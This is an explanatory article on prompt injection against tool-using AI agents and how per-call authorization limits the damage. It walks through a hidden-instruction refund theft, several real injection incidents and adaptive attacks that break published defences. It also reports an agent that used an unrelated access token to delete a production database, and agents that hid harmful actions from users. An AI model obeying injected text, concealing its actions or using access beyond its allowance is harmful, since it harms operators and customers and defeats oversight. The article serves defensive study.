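# Restricting what AI agents can do when the documents they read may carry an attacker's instructions

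## Agents, permissions and instructions hidden in documents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as sending email, running code, editing files or making payments, with permissions granted by a person or company. Much of the text it reads comes from other sources, such as incoming email, web pages, shared documents and the output of other programs. Anyone who can write that text can put instructions in it, and language models sometimes follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. No known method stops it reliably, so the damage depends heavily on what the agent's permissions allow, and many of those permissions were designed to limit harm from accidental mistakes rather than attacks.

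### From text to action

A fictional shop with an ordinary setup uses 20 copies of the same support agent to answer customer email. The copies work through one mailbox, looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending replies.

A customer emails a shop to say that a mug arrived broken. The shop's software sends the model the company's instructions, a list of the available tools and the text of the email. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request containing the name of a tool (order lookup) and its arguments (the order number). Ordinary code reads the request, queries the order database and adds the result to the conversation. The code then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may next call a tool to issue a refund, and after that one to reply to the customer. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call.

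Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's, but the model still only requests their use. Conventional software therefore always sits between a request and its effect, and that software can block the request.

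### Why text in an email can work as an instruction

The company's instructions, the customer's email, the lookup result and the model's own earlier output all reach the model as one sequence of word fragments called tokens. Markers divide the sequence into roles such as "user" and "tool output". Developers train models to follow instructions in some roles and to treat the text in others only as information.

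Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role markers determine which role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. When they then gave it text whose style and marker disagreed, its output followed the style. Text that sounded like a user was classified as user text even inside the marker for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. This is decent evidence that the confusion drives real attacks and is not an artifact of the classifier.

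The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people mostly worried about users who typed hostile prompts themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation can place instructions in material that the application will later retrieve, such as a web page, code in a public repository, or an email that an assistant processes. They named this technique indirect prompt injection. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser. They also found that injected text could control whether and how an application called other services. For agents, this is the most important finding, because an agent that follows injected instructions may take actions such as moving money, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

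Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries fixed that by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never interprets the contents as a command. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix isn't available for language models. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Labelling the data, or training the model to prefer its owner's instructions, makes attacks harder but doesn't create that separation. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem. Even if that forecast is wrong, designers have enough reason to restrict agents now,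 because nobody can promise today that a given model will ignore instructions hidden in a given email.

The shared input also lets text from one source supply a detail that should come from another. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file one report in a named code repository. Hidden text in a PDF can make the agent use a different repository. The same error can happen without an attacker when the extraction step runs all the text together and the agent mistakes a table header for the repository's name. Both errors arise from the shared input, but an attacker can choose which repository is substituted.

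### What the attacker controls

The adversary usually considered in this field can only write text. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes an adversary that "controls content, not code". The content may be an email body, a support ticket, a product description, a retrieved web page or a message from another agent. The adversary cannot change the software that runs the agent, the tools, or the policy that sets what the agent may do. It may well be a paying customer, and it has no stolen passwords or accomplice inside the company.

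*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) sets nearly the same limits on the attacker in a set of machine-checked proofs. The attacker chooses the untrusted content but not the task plan, the trusted inputs or the component that allows and denies calls. Dongol also lets the attacker choose which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys, and the resulting call may draw on everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. This assumption is pessimistic about models, but it is useful because a restriction that holds under it doesn't depend on how often any particular model follows injected instructions. Mellafe Zuvic puts that rate at 19% of trials on average for flagship models and 60% for cheaper ones, counting attempted calls.

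The model is therefore outside the trusted part of the system. Mellafe Zuvic treats it as an "untrusted parser", a component that turns text into proposed actions but has no authority to approve them. The same approach covers a model sabotaged during training, because a hidden backdoor and an injected email both lead to a tool call that must be allowed or refused.

Attackers already target AI assistants outside the laboratory. In October 2026, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

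### Whose permission is it?

The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, requires every program and user to operate with only the permissions the job needs. The classic argument for the rule is mainly that it limits damage from accidents and errors, since a program can't mistakenly ruin a file it has no access to.

The support agent breaks the rule because its tools use credentials that the shop set up once, for all 20 copies and all customers. Few shops would notice this.

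| Tool | What the model fills in | What the credentials permit | What one customer's email calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Which message | Every message in the support mailbox | That message and its thread |
| Look up order | Order number or search terms | Any customer's orders, with names and addresses | The sender's own orders |
| Issue refund | Order, amount, receiving account | Any order, up to the price paid, to any account | The sender's order, to the card that paid for it |
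| Send reply | Recipient and text | Any address, from the shop's own domain | The sender |

The last two columns differ because each new email comes from a different customer, and it is easier to give the agent access to all orders than to work out which one each email concerns. The refund tool can pay into any account because some customers' cards have expired. Both choices are reasonable if the worst risk is that the agent gets confused.

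The two classic ways to record who may do what are access control lists and capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines an access control list as a list, kept for an object, of the principals that may use it. A principal is any person or program that can hold permissions. The tutorial defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, proves the holder may use the object named on it. (The word does not refer here to a model's skill.)

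The difference between access control lists and capabilities matters when a program acts for someone else. Under an access control list, the program names a resource and the system checks whether the program may use it. The request doesn't specify which of the program's rights it relies on, or on whose behalf it is made. The program's permissions therefore apply to whatever it requests under its own identity, which security researchers call ambient authority. A capability both identifies a resource and proves the right to use it, so a program that hasn't been given a capability for a file cannot even request that file.

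The shop's agent runs on ambient authority, and so do agents in real companies. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a month of authorised attacks on two agents that a company's staff used through the workplace chat service Slack. The agents acted through service accounts with excessive permissions when they should have used the permissions of the person asking, so someone with few permissions of their own could use the agent's.

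### The confused deputy

The title of Beede's poster refers to a much older case, which Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file called STAT in the same directory. They gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were also there, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler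 passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could have refused file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused anything in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could have refused BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file. The code was correct until someone added the license, and finding the error would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

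Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its license, and no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protecting. Capabilities solve the problem differently. The compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user gives it another for the file that will receive the debugging output. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot give the compiler one.

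The shop example matches the Tymshare case almost part for part. The agent corresponds to the compiler, its payment key to the home files license, and the person who wrote the email to the user. The arguments of the refund call, above all the receiving account, correspond to the file name. The payment provider is like the operating system in that it checks only whether the key is valid. The shop could lose its money, as Tymshare lost its billing file.

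The comparison understates the agent's problem in two respects. First, Tymshare's user could choose only a file name, and the compiler's code fixed everything else, whereas text in an email can influence which tool the agent calls, with what arguments and how many times. Second, the compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such lines. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" because designers can only reduce its confusion, whereas they could remove it from the classical kind. Capabilities still help, provided that ordinary software decides which tickets to issue for each email. Giving the model a ticket for every order in the database would recreate the problem with the home files license.

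### One email to the support desk

Suppose a stranger writes to the shop about a late parcel, and the message contains a hidden instruction for the agent to refund a large recent order to the stranger's account. The shop's software puts the whole message in the conversation, and the model follows that instruction.

First the model requests a search of recent orders. Its credentials permit this, and the search returns another customer's order for a $640 coffee machine, so the stranger never needed to know an order number. Next the model requests a $640 refund on that order to the stranger's account. The shop's software confirms that the refund tool exists and that the arguments have the right format, but it doesn't compare the receiving account with the card that paid for the order. The payment provider confirms that the key is valid. The refund goes through, and the agent sends the stranger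 a polite note about the parcel. Every component except the model worked as designed, and the model stayed within its permissions.

David C measures the impact of tools exposed in this way by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. The third column of the table therefore lists what anyone who writes to the shop may be able to do.

Researchers have demonstrated equivalent attacks using two of the other permissions. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a set of demonstrations from 2025, showed that an outsider could make a customer-service agent built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio hand over the company's entire customer database. That injection no longer works, and the researchers received an $8,000 bounty for it. Permission to send email is also dangerous, even though it moves no money. In September 2026, Heaton's *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*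 described how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire got customer-service chatbots to send what amounted to phishing messages from the companies' own support addresses, which customers had good reason to trust.

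## How a deliberate attack differs from an operator's mistake

The shop's permissions suit an agent that is occasionally confused. Other companies restrict confused agents much more carefully, so their controls are a better test of whether protection against mistakes also works against an attacker. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes one set of controls and the accident that led to it. Malhotra works on the Anthropic team that maintains the systems for testing and merging the company's code.

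A cleanup agent had listed computing jobs it judged no longer useful and was about to delete them. One stage of its pipeline returned nothing, which left the delete command without a filter, so it matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training runs that may not have saved their progress. The agent stayed within its permissions because it was using Malhotra's own access token, and Malhotra was allowed to delete jobs.

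Taking away that right would only have moved the problem, because the agent would eventually have needed to make a legitimate deletion and a person would have had to step in. Malhotra proposes a budget instead of a yes-or-no permission. Agents may take actions whose failures are obvious, and people keep those whose failures could go unnoticed. Every action that changes something has a limit that refills over time. The team watches the agent's total activity for anything unusual. An "undo test" checks whether the agent could reverse a wrong action by itself, and how bad the damage would be. These controls fit the accident well, since Malhotra estimates that a limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of jobs.

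### The same controls against an attacker

Malhotra's example of a loud failure comes from a service that switches off unreliable tests. If an agent wrongly switches a test back on, the build turns red and someone switches the test off again. If it wrongly switches a test off, every check stays green and a bug can reach production. The agent may therefore switch tests on but not off. This rule still works if an attacker takes over the agent, because the attacker could do little more than annoy people with red builds. It works because the permitted action is nearly harmless whoever chooses it, which has little to do with the failure being loud.

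A deliberate attack can avoid the complaints that would expose a mistake. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong order by mistake, the customer who was expecting the money complains. An attacker can pick an order whose buyer never asked for a refund, so no customer is expecting money. The operator can't rely on the agent's own account of its work to reveal the attack either. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, reports 8,648 successful attacks in three weeks.

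The refilling limit holds up better against an attacker because ordinary software does the counting, and as Malhotra points out, prompt injection can't make that software ignore a number. After the accident, a neighbouring team at Anthropic capped deletions at a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace (a section of a computing cluster, often belonging to one team or person). People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session. The cap would fail if an agent could get a fresh allowance by changing its name, so a separate program stamps the agent's identity on each request.

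The cap gives less protection against an attacker, though. A runaway loop deletes whichever jobs come up first and hits the cap within seconds. An attacker can delete the most valuable jobs, stop just below the cap, come back when it refills, and do the same in every other namespace the agent can reach. The total loss then depends on how long it takes someone to notice. A cap on writes also doesn't limit reads, so an attacker can have the agent search the shop's orders for names and addresses and send out the results in a single email.

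Malhotra illustrates monitoring of total activity with an agent that opens an investigation whenever a test job fails. One morning the number of investigations rose far above normal, and an alert went to the engineer on duty. Each investigation looked reasonable, but a single infrastructure fault was causing dozens of jobs to fail. The team then told the agent to look for shared causes first. Malhotra calls this kind of alert a smoke detector rather than a lock. An attacker who can guess the normal level can stay close to it. If the shop issues 200 refunds a day, one more for $640 doesn't stand out in the count. The alert forces an attacker to work slowly, which helps against harms that need volume, such as sending spam. When a harm needs only one call, the alert can only report the loss afterwards.

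The undo test is probably the most useful of the four, but both of its questions need changing. The first is whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself. An agent following an attacker's instructions won't, so someone else has to be able to. The second is how bad the damage would be if the agent got the operation wrong. People naturally answer this with a typical error in mind, but for an attack they have to assume the most harmful arguments the tool accepts.

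Disclosing private data fails this stricter test, however small the disclosure, because nobody can make a stranger forget a customer list. Malhotra requires a second person to approve any action that fails. Applied strictly, that rule would cover every email the shop's agent sends, since any of them could carry private data, and the agent would then save the shop little work. The undo test correctly identifies the dangerous permission, but it isn't enough for an agent that both reads private data and writes to strangers.

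### Likely actions and permitted actions

Ross Anderson and Roger Needham named the older form of this distinction in their 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer*. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts Satan's computer with "Murphy's computer", on which a program has to keep working despite random errors and mistakes. Rare failures stay rare on Murphy's computer, so engineers can sensibly fix the common ones and live with the rest. That approach fails on Satan's computer because an attacker can cause a rare failure at will.

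A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Let *a* stand for anything the agent's permissions allow, including a whole series of tool calls. Let *L(a)* be the loss it would cause and *p(a)* the probability that the agent does it by mistake. Then:

Expected loss from mistakes = the sum of *p(a)* × *L(a)* over all permitted actions

Worst-case loss from an attack = the largest *L(a)* among all permitted actions

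Probabilities affect the expected loss but not the worst-case loss. Suppose a shop's agent issues 200 refunds a day, and 1% of them are wrong, by $25 on average. Mistakes then cost the shop about $50 a day. If the shop has $90,000 worth of orders that are still refundable, the worst-case loss is $90,000, because the agent can refund any order to any account.

Different fixes reduce these two figures. A better model that makes half as many mistakes reduces the expected loss to $25 a day but leaves the worst case at $90,000. If the shop instead keeps the old model but allows refunds only on the email sender's own orders, the expected loss hardly changes, because the agent seldom picked someone else's order. The worst case for a single email, however, drops to whatever its sender has spent at the shop. A permission that the agent never misuses by accident adds nothing to the expected loss, but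 it can add more to the worst case than any other permission.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. The attacker put instructions in the description field of a web form for sales enquiries. The text sat in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, and the agent then sent customer data to an outside server. Salesforce had a list of trusted domains, but one of them had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars. There is practically no chance that a confused agent would send customer records to that domain by accident, but it was the obvious choice for an attacker.

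The worst-case loss assumes that the attack works. A fuller estimate multiplies that loss by the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. Training the model to resist injection lowers the probability, and tighter permissions lower the loss. Attackers can raise the probability again by making more attempts.

### Many agents and quiet trials

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether agents fail together. Suppose that each of the shop's 20 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, independently of the others. An average of 0.2 agents fail each day, and two or more fail on the same day less than once in 50 days. Suppose instead that all 20 read the same returns policy page, which an attacker has edited, and that each day the edit has a 1% chance of making them all fail and otherwise affects none of them. The average is still 0.2 agents a day, but when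 one agent fails, all 20 do, so a limit set for each agent allows 20 times as much damage as the shop intended.

An attack may not affect every copy of a model, since copies don't always respond identically to the same text. Mistakes can also share a cause, as the failing test jobs at Anthropic did. But an attacker can create a shared cause deliberately, and using a variety of models doesn't fully prevent this. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's public attack contests, Zou reported that 15–50% of attacks also worked on other models.

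Attackers can also behave well for as long as someone is checking. A shop that runs its agent for a month without trouble learns a good deal about the agent's mistakes but may learn little about attacks. Singh (2026) proves this in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, using an attacker that does nothing until the system has passed its assessment. Until the attack starts, the records have exactly the same statistical pattern as those of a system that nobody is attacking, so no test of those records can distinguish the two.

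If an attack stays inactive during the assessment, the expected number of extra violations afterwards is *H* × (*v* − *c*) × *s*. Here *H* is the number of tasks a system performs without inspection after passing, *v* is the chance of a violation on each task once the attack is active, *c* is that chance without an attack, and *s* is the probability that an unattacked system passes. With 1,000 tasks, an attack that works half the time, no violations otherwise and a 95% pass rate, the expected number is 475. A stricter assessment lowers it only if it also fails more systems that nobody is attacking.

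The proof assumes that the attacker can tell when the system has passed, keeps its access afterwards, and faces no further checks. Singh tried the strategy on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. The strategy produced 1.98 extra violations for every four tasks after approval. The proof doesn't depend on which model the agent uses, but the experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, which is old and small, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

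Continued monitoring did help when Singh let the monitor permanently withdraw the agent's permission to work once the evidence turned bad. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and running score. The agent also completed fewer tasks, because it could not work after losing permission. Monitoring total activity is therefore more useful against an attacker when the monitor can stop the agent as well as alert someone. Usual practice tends toward adding access rather than withdrawing it, and O'Reilly's article warns that each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer.

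### How often current models obey hidden instructions

Published attack success rates range from zero to well above 90%, largely because they count different things.

OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to write injections. The headline figure from these tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of individual queries in which the model withstood the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in production.

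Gray Swan's benchmark gives the attacker several attempts at each scenario and estimates the chance that at least one works. The test of GPT-6 Astra used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results for Anthropic's Claude models from Gray Swan's test and from Anthropic's own test of browser agents. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that separate coding agents from agents that work through a graphical interface.

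| Model | Test | Attempts counted | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 1 query | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections | 1 query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
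| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen agent, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen agent, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen agent, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

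Progress within each test is large. For example, the per-query rate fell eighteenfold between two successive OpenAI models. These figures go out of date quickly. By November 2026, Mowshowitz was reviewing a newer Anthropic model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra has an attack success rate of 0.21% on OpenAI's own test and 8.5% on Gray Swan's. Part of the gap arises because Gray Swan's test allows 15 attempts instead of one. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so the model has practised on the kind of attack in OpenAI's test, while Gray Swan's attacks come from outside the company. For someone deciding what an agent may do, the rate for repeated attempts is usually the relevant one, because an attacker can easily send another email.

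The Opus 4.6 rows show how much the tools matter: no attack succeeded when the model worked as a coding agent, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a screen. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some targets must have been far harder than others. Repeating a failed attack on the same target is therefore less likely to succeed than that calculation suggests, and an attacker gains more by moving on to another target.

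No attacks succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of everything attackers might try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so that limit may not hold against them.

People in Gray Swan's competition succeeded in about 3% of their attempts, 8,648 out of more than 272,000, against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The successes exclude attacks that did the harm but failed to hide it, and the attempts include early tries by people who were still learning. A better attacker succeeds much more often. When OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios and tested attackers against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and human attackers did so in 13%.

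### Defences tested by attackers who know them

Fixed collections of attacks are also limited because the defender may have had time to prepare for them, and the attacks can't change in response. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks against each of 12 published defences. Some of the defences targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get round the model's rules.

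The team's automated attacks all work as a loop. A program proposes attack texts, scores how close each came to its goal, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch. The team ran versions based on reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and the model's internal gradients. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The reported attack success rate had originally been near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks raised it above 90% for most of them.

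Two defences for agents worked much better against standard attacks than against attacks adapted to them. Spotlighting marks off text in the prompt with special delimiters to show the model what to trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

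Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their percentages therefore don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, and the defences they broke are not the ones inside GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5. Their results are still a reason to distrust a low success rate for recorded attacks. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks date from months before Astra's release, so Astra's 8.5% doesn't measure how often attacks developed against Astra itself would succeed.

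### Are models becoming safe enough to relax the restrictions?

Restrictions prevent the agent from finishing some tasks and require it to ask questions every day. If models rarely obey injected instructions, it is reasonable to ask whether the restrictions are still worthwhile.

The evidence for relaxing them is better than many security researchers expected. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes, said that attack success on Opus 5 drops to "~0" when the company combines the model's own resistance with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode. Developers can also close newly discovered holes quickly. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a type of attack, found by an early version of GPT-Red, that imitates the model's own reasoning. It worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10%. (This was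 a direct attack, in which the user writes the hostile text.)

A low success rate justifies relaxing restrictions where the worst-case loss is small, such as a $20 voucher, because the expected loss is trivial and a person's approval would cost more than it saves. It doesn't justify relaxing them for a permission that can empty an account or disclose a database. Even at Astra's 0.21% per query, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails with independent chances would have an 88% probability of succeeding at least once. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that real attempts are not independent, so 88% is probably too high for a single target. But attackers can choose among thousands of companies, and they will spend more effort where the permissions are worth more.

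Cherny's figure is also a weak argument for removing restrictions, because one of the layers behind it, Auto Mode, is a restriction that screens the agent's actions before they run. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, despite its progress, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Harm from agents that nobody attacked

Another objection is that focusing on attackers misses most of the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. *Designing Safe Agent Permissions* (Ugochukwu, 2026) retells the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when its credentials didn't match. It searched the code for a way round the problem and found an access token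 in an unrelated file. The agent used this token, which gave blanket permissions at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, including the right to delete production storage.

PocketOS doesn't seem unusual. Ugochukwu cites a review by the security company Cyera, which verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses among 7,246 public reports. In 188 of these incidents (55%), an autonomous system caused harm in production without any attacker.

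OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment or a disclosure of data, in 18.8% of them. GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%, many times its per-query rate for obeying injections. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, so neither percentage estimates how often the models would cause harm in ordinary office work. When OpenAI also gave Astra a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but disclosures barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

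This objection is partly right about priorities. A company that protected its agents only against injection would still have lost the PocketOS database, and it will probably meet a confused agent before it meets a competent attacker. The incident count is weaker evidence about where the largest losses lie, because it gives a deleted database the same weight as a minor error and covers only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. A company notices within minutes that a database is missing but may never notice that one was copied, particularly if the agent conceals what it did, as agents did in every successful attack in Gray Swan's competition. The count also reflects how hard attackers have tried so far, which can change much faster than a model's error rate.

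Many repairs protect against both mistakes and attacks, but some protect against only one. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have saved the PocketOS database whether the agent was confused or hijacked. A rule that tightened permissions after the agent had read a stranger's text would not have helped PocketOS, because by Crane's account no injected text was involved. Backups that the token couldn't reach would have let the company recover within hours, but they would not help a shop whose customers' addresses had already gone to a stranger.

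## Authorizing each call by its arguments

The stranger who took $640 from the shop used only tools the agent was supposed to have. Removing the refund tool would have prevented the theft but also ended refunds. The shop needs to allow a refund to the card that paid and refuse one to a stranger's account, and both are calls to the same tool.

Per-call authorization is easy to confuse with two other controls. A tool list sets which tools the model may request. A type check confirms that a request has the right form, for example that the amount is a number and the account is text. Per-call authorization determines whether a call with these specific values is allowed for this person and task. The stranger's refund passed the tool list and the type check but did not go through per-call authorization.

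*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from the AgentDojo benchmark. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes standing payment 7 to 1,200. But an attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to change standing payment 6, the user's Spotify subscription, so that the money goes to the attacker. Both calls use the same tool, so a defence that checks only tool names has to allow both or refuse both. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that a plain tool list stopped none of 200 simulated attacks that each changed an argument.

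Another model may also miss the bad argument. *PROVISO* (2026) describes a case in which the user asked only for an extra payment to cover a price rise, but a guard model approved a change to the recipient of a scheduled payment. The new account number came from the subject line of a transaction.

### What common frameworks check

Many developers use a framework to run their agent's tool calls. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general toolkits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit found that none of the three had a check, switched on by default, that compares the actual argument values with a policy and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

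LangChain finds the requested tool by name, usually validates the form of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but a function's return value can't block it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and, if it doesn't, sends the model a "not found" message without raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with restricted-permission keys, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

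To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code carried it out against a mock payment system, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit covers default settings in particular versions. Developers can add their own checks or an approval step, and Stripe's remote server, which the audit didn't cover, may check more than the public code does. Mellafe Zuvic therefore doesn't report these gaps as vulnerabilities. They are still dangerous, because a developer who has listed the tools and defined the argument types could easily think no further checks were needed.

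### One refund through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools and makes its decisions without a model. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds only on the sender's own orders, to the card used for payment, and up to $150 each. It also requires an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets a payment provider recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The stranger's email then leads the agent to request the $640 refund.

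1. **Tool scope.** ScopeGate looks for the refund tool in the policy and finds it. It would refuse a tool that the policy didn't mention.
2. **Allowed values.** It compares each restricted argument with a list of permitted values. The coffee machine isn't one of the sender's orders, so ScopeGate denies the call and the refund tool never runs. If the stranger had named an order of their own, the receiving account would have failed instead.
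3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so $640 would have failed here too.
4. **Idempotency key.** The shop's software, not the model, must have supplied a key.
5. **Default denial.** Only a call that passes every check goes ahead. If the checking code itself hits an error, the answer is also no.

An $18 refund for the broken mug, to the card that paid for it, passes.

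In the published test, the list of permitted accounts contains one fixed merchant account. The shop needs a different list for each email, so its software has to look up the sender's orders before the agent starts and not change the list during the conversation. It also has to verify who the sender is, since anyone can type someone else's address into the "From" line.

Some bad refunds still get through. A customer whose mug arrived intact can talk the agent into a refund, because the order, card and amount are all permitted. The ceiling applies to each refund separately, so limiting the total requires a cumulative cap. ScopeGate checks only that an idempotency key is present, so the payment provider still has to reject duplicates.

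### How much the tests prove

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways of getting an unauthorised call past ScopeGate, including invisible characters, lookalike letters, altered tool names and values of the wrong type. None worked on the current version, but one had worked on an earlier prototype, which accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount. The prototype refused amounts above the ceiling, but NaN got through because a comparison such as "NaN is greater than 150" is false in programming languages. The repaired code rejects NaN because it accepts an amount only if it is finite and within the range.

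In another test, a model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and saw ScopeGate's reason for each refusal before trying again. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised requests. Of the other attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.

Zero out of 29 would be weak evidence about a model's behaviour, but here the result mostly follows from the design. If the code compares an account number with a fixed list, no wording in an email can change the answer. The tests can find programming errors, and the NaN bug shows that these are a real risk. The same person wrote the code and the 48 attacks, the payments were simulated, and the tests left out timing attacks, attacks that build up over several calls, and attempts by several agents to corrupt the policy. The evidence on convenience is weaker. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls in the main control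 test, but with so few calls the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%.

### Who writes the rules?

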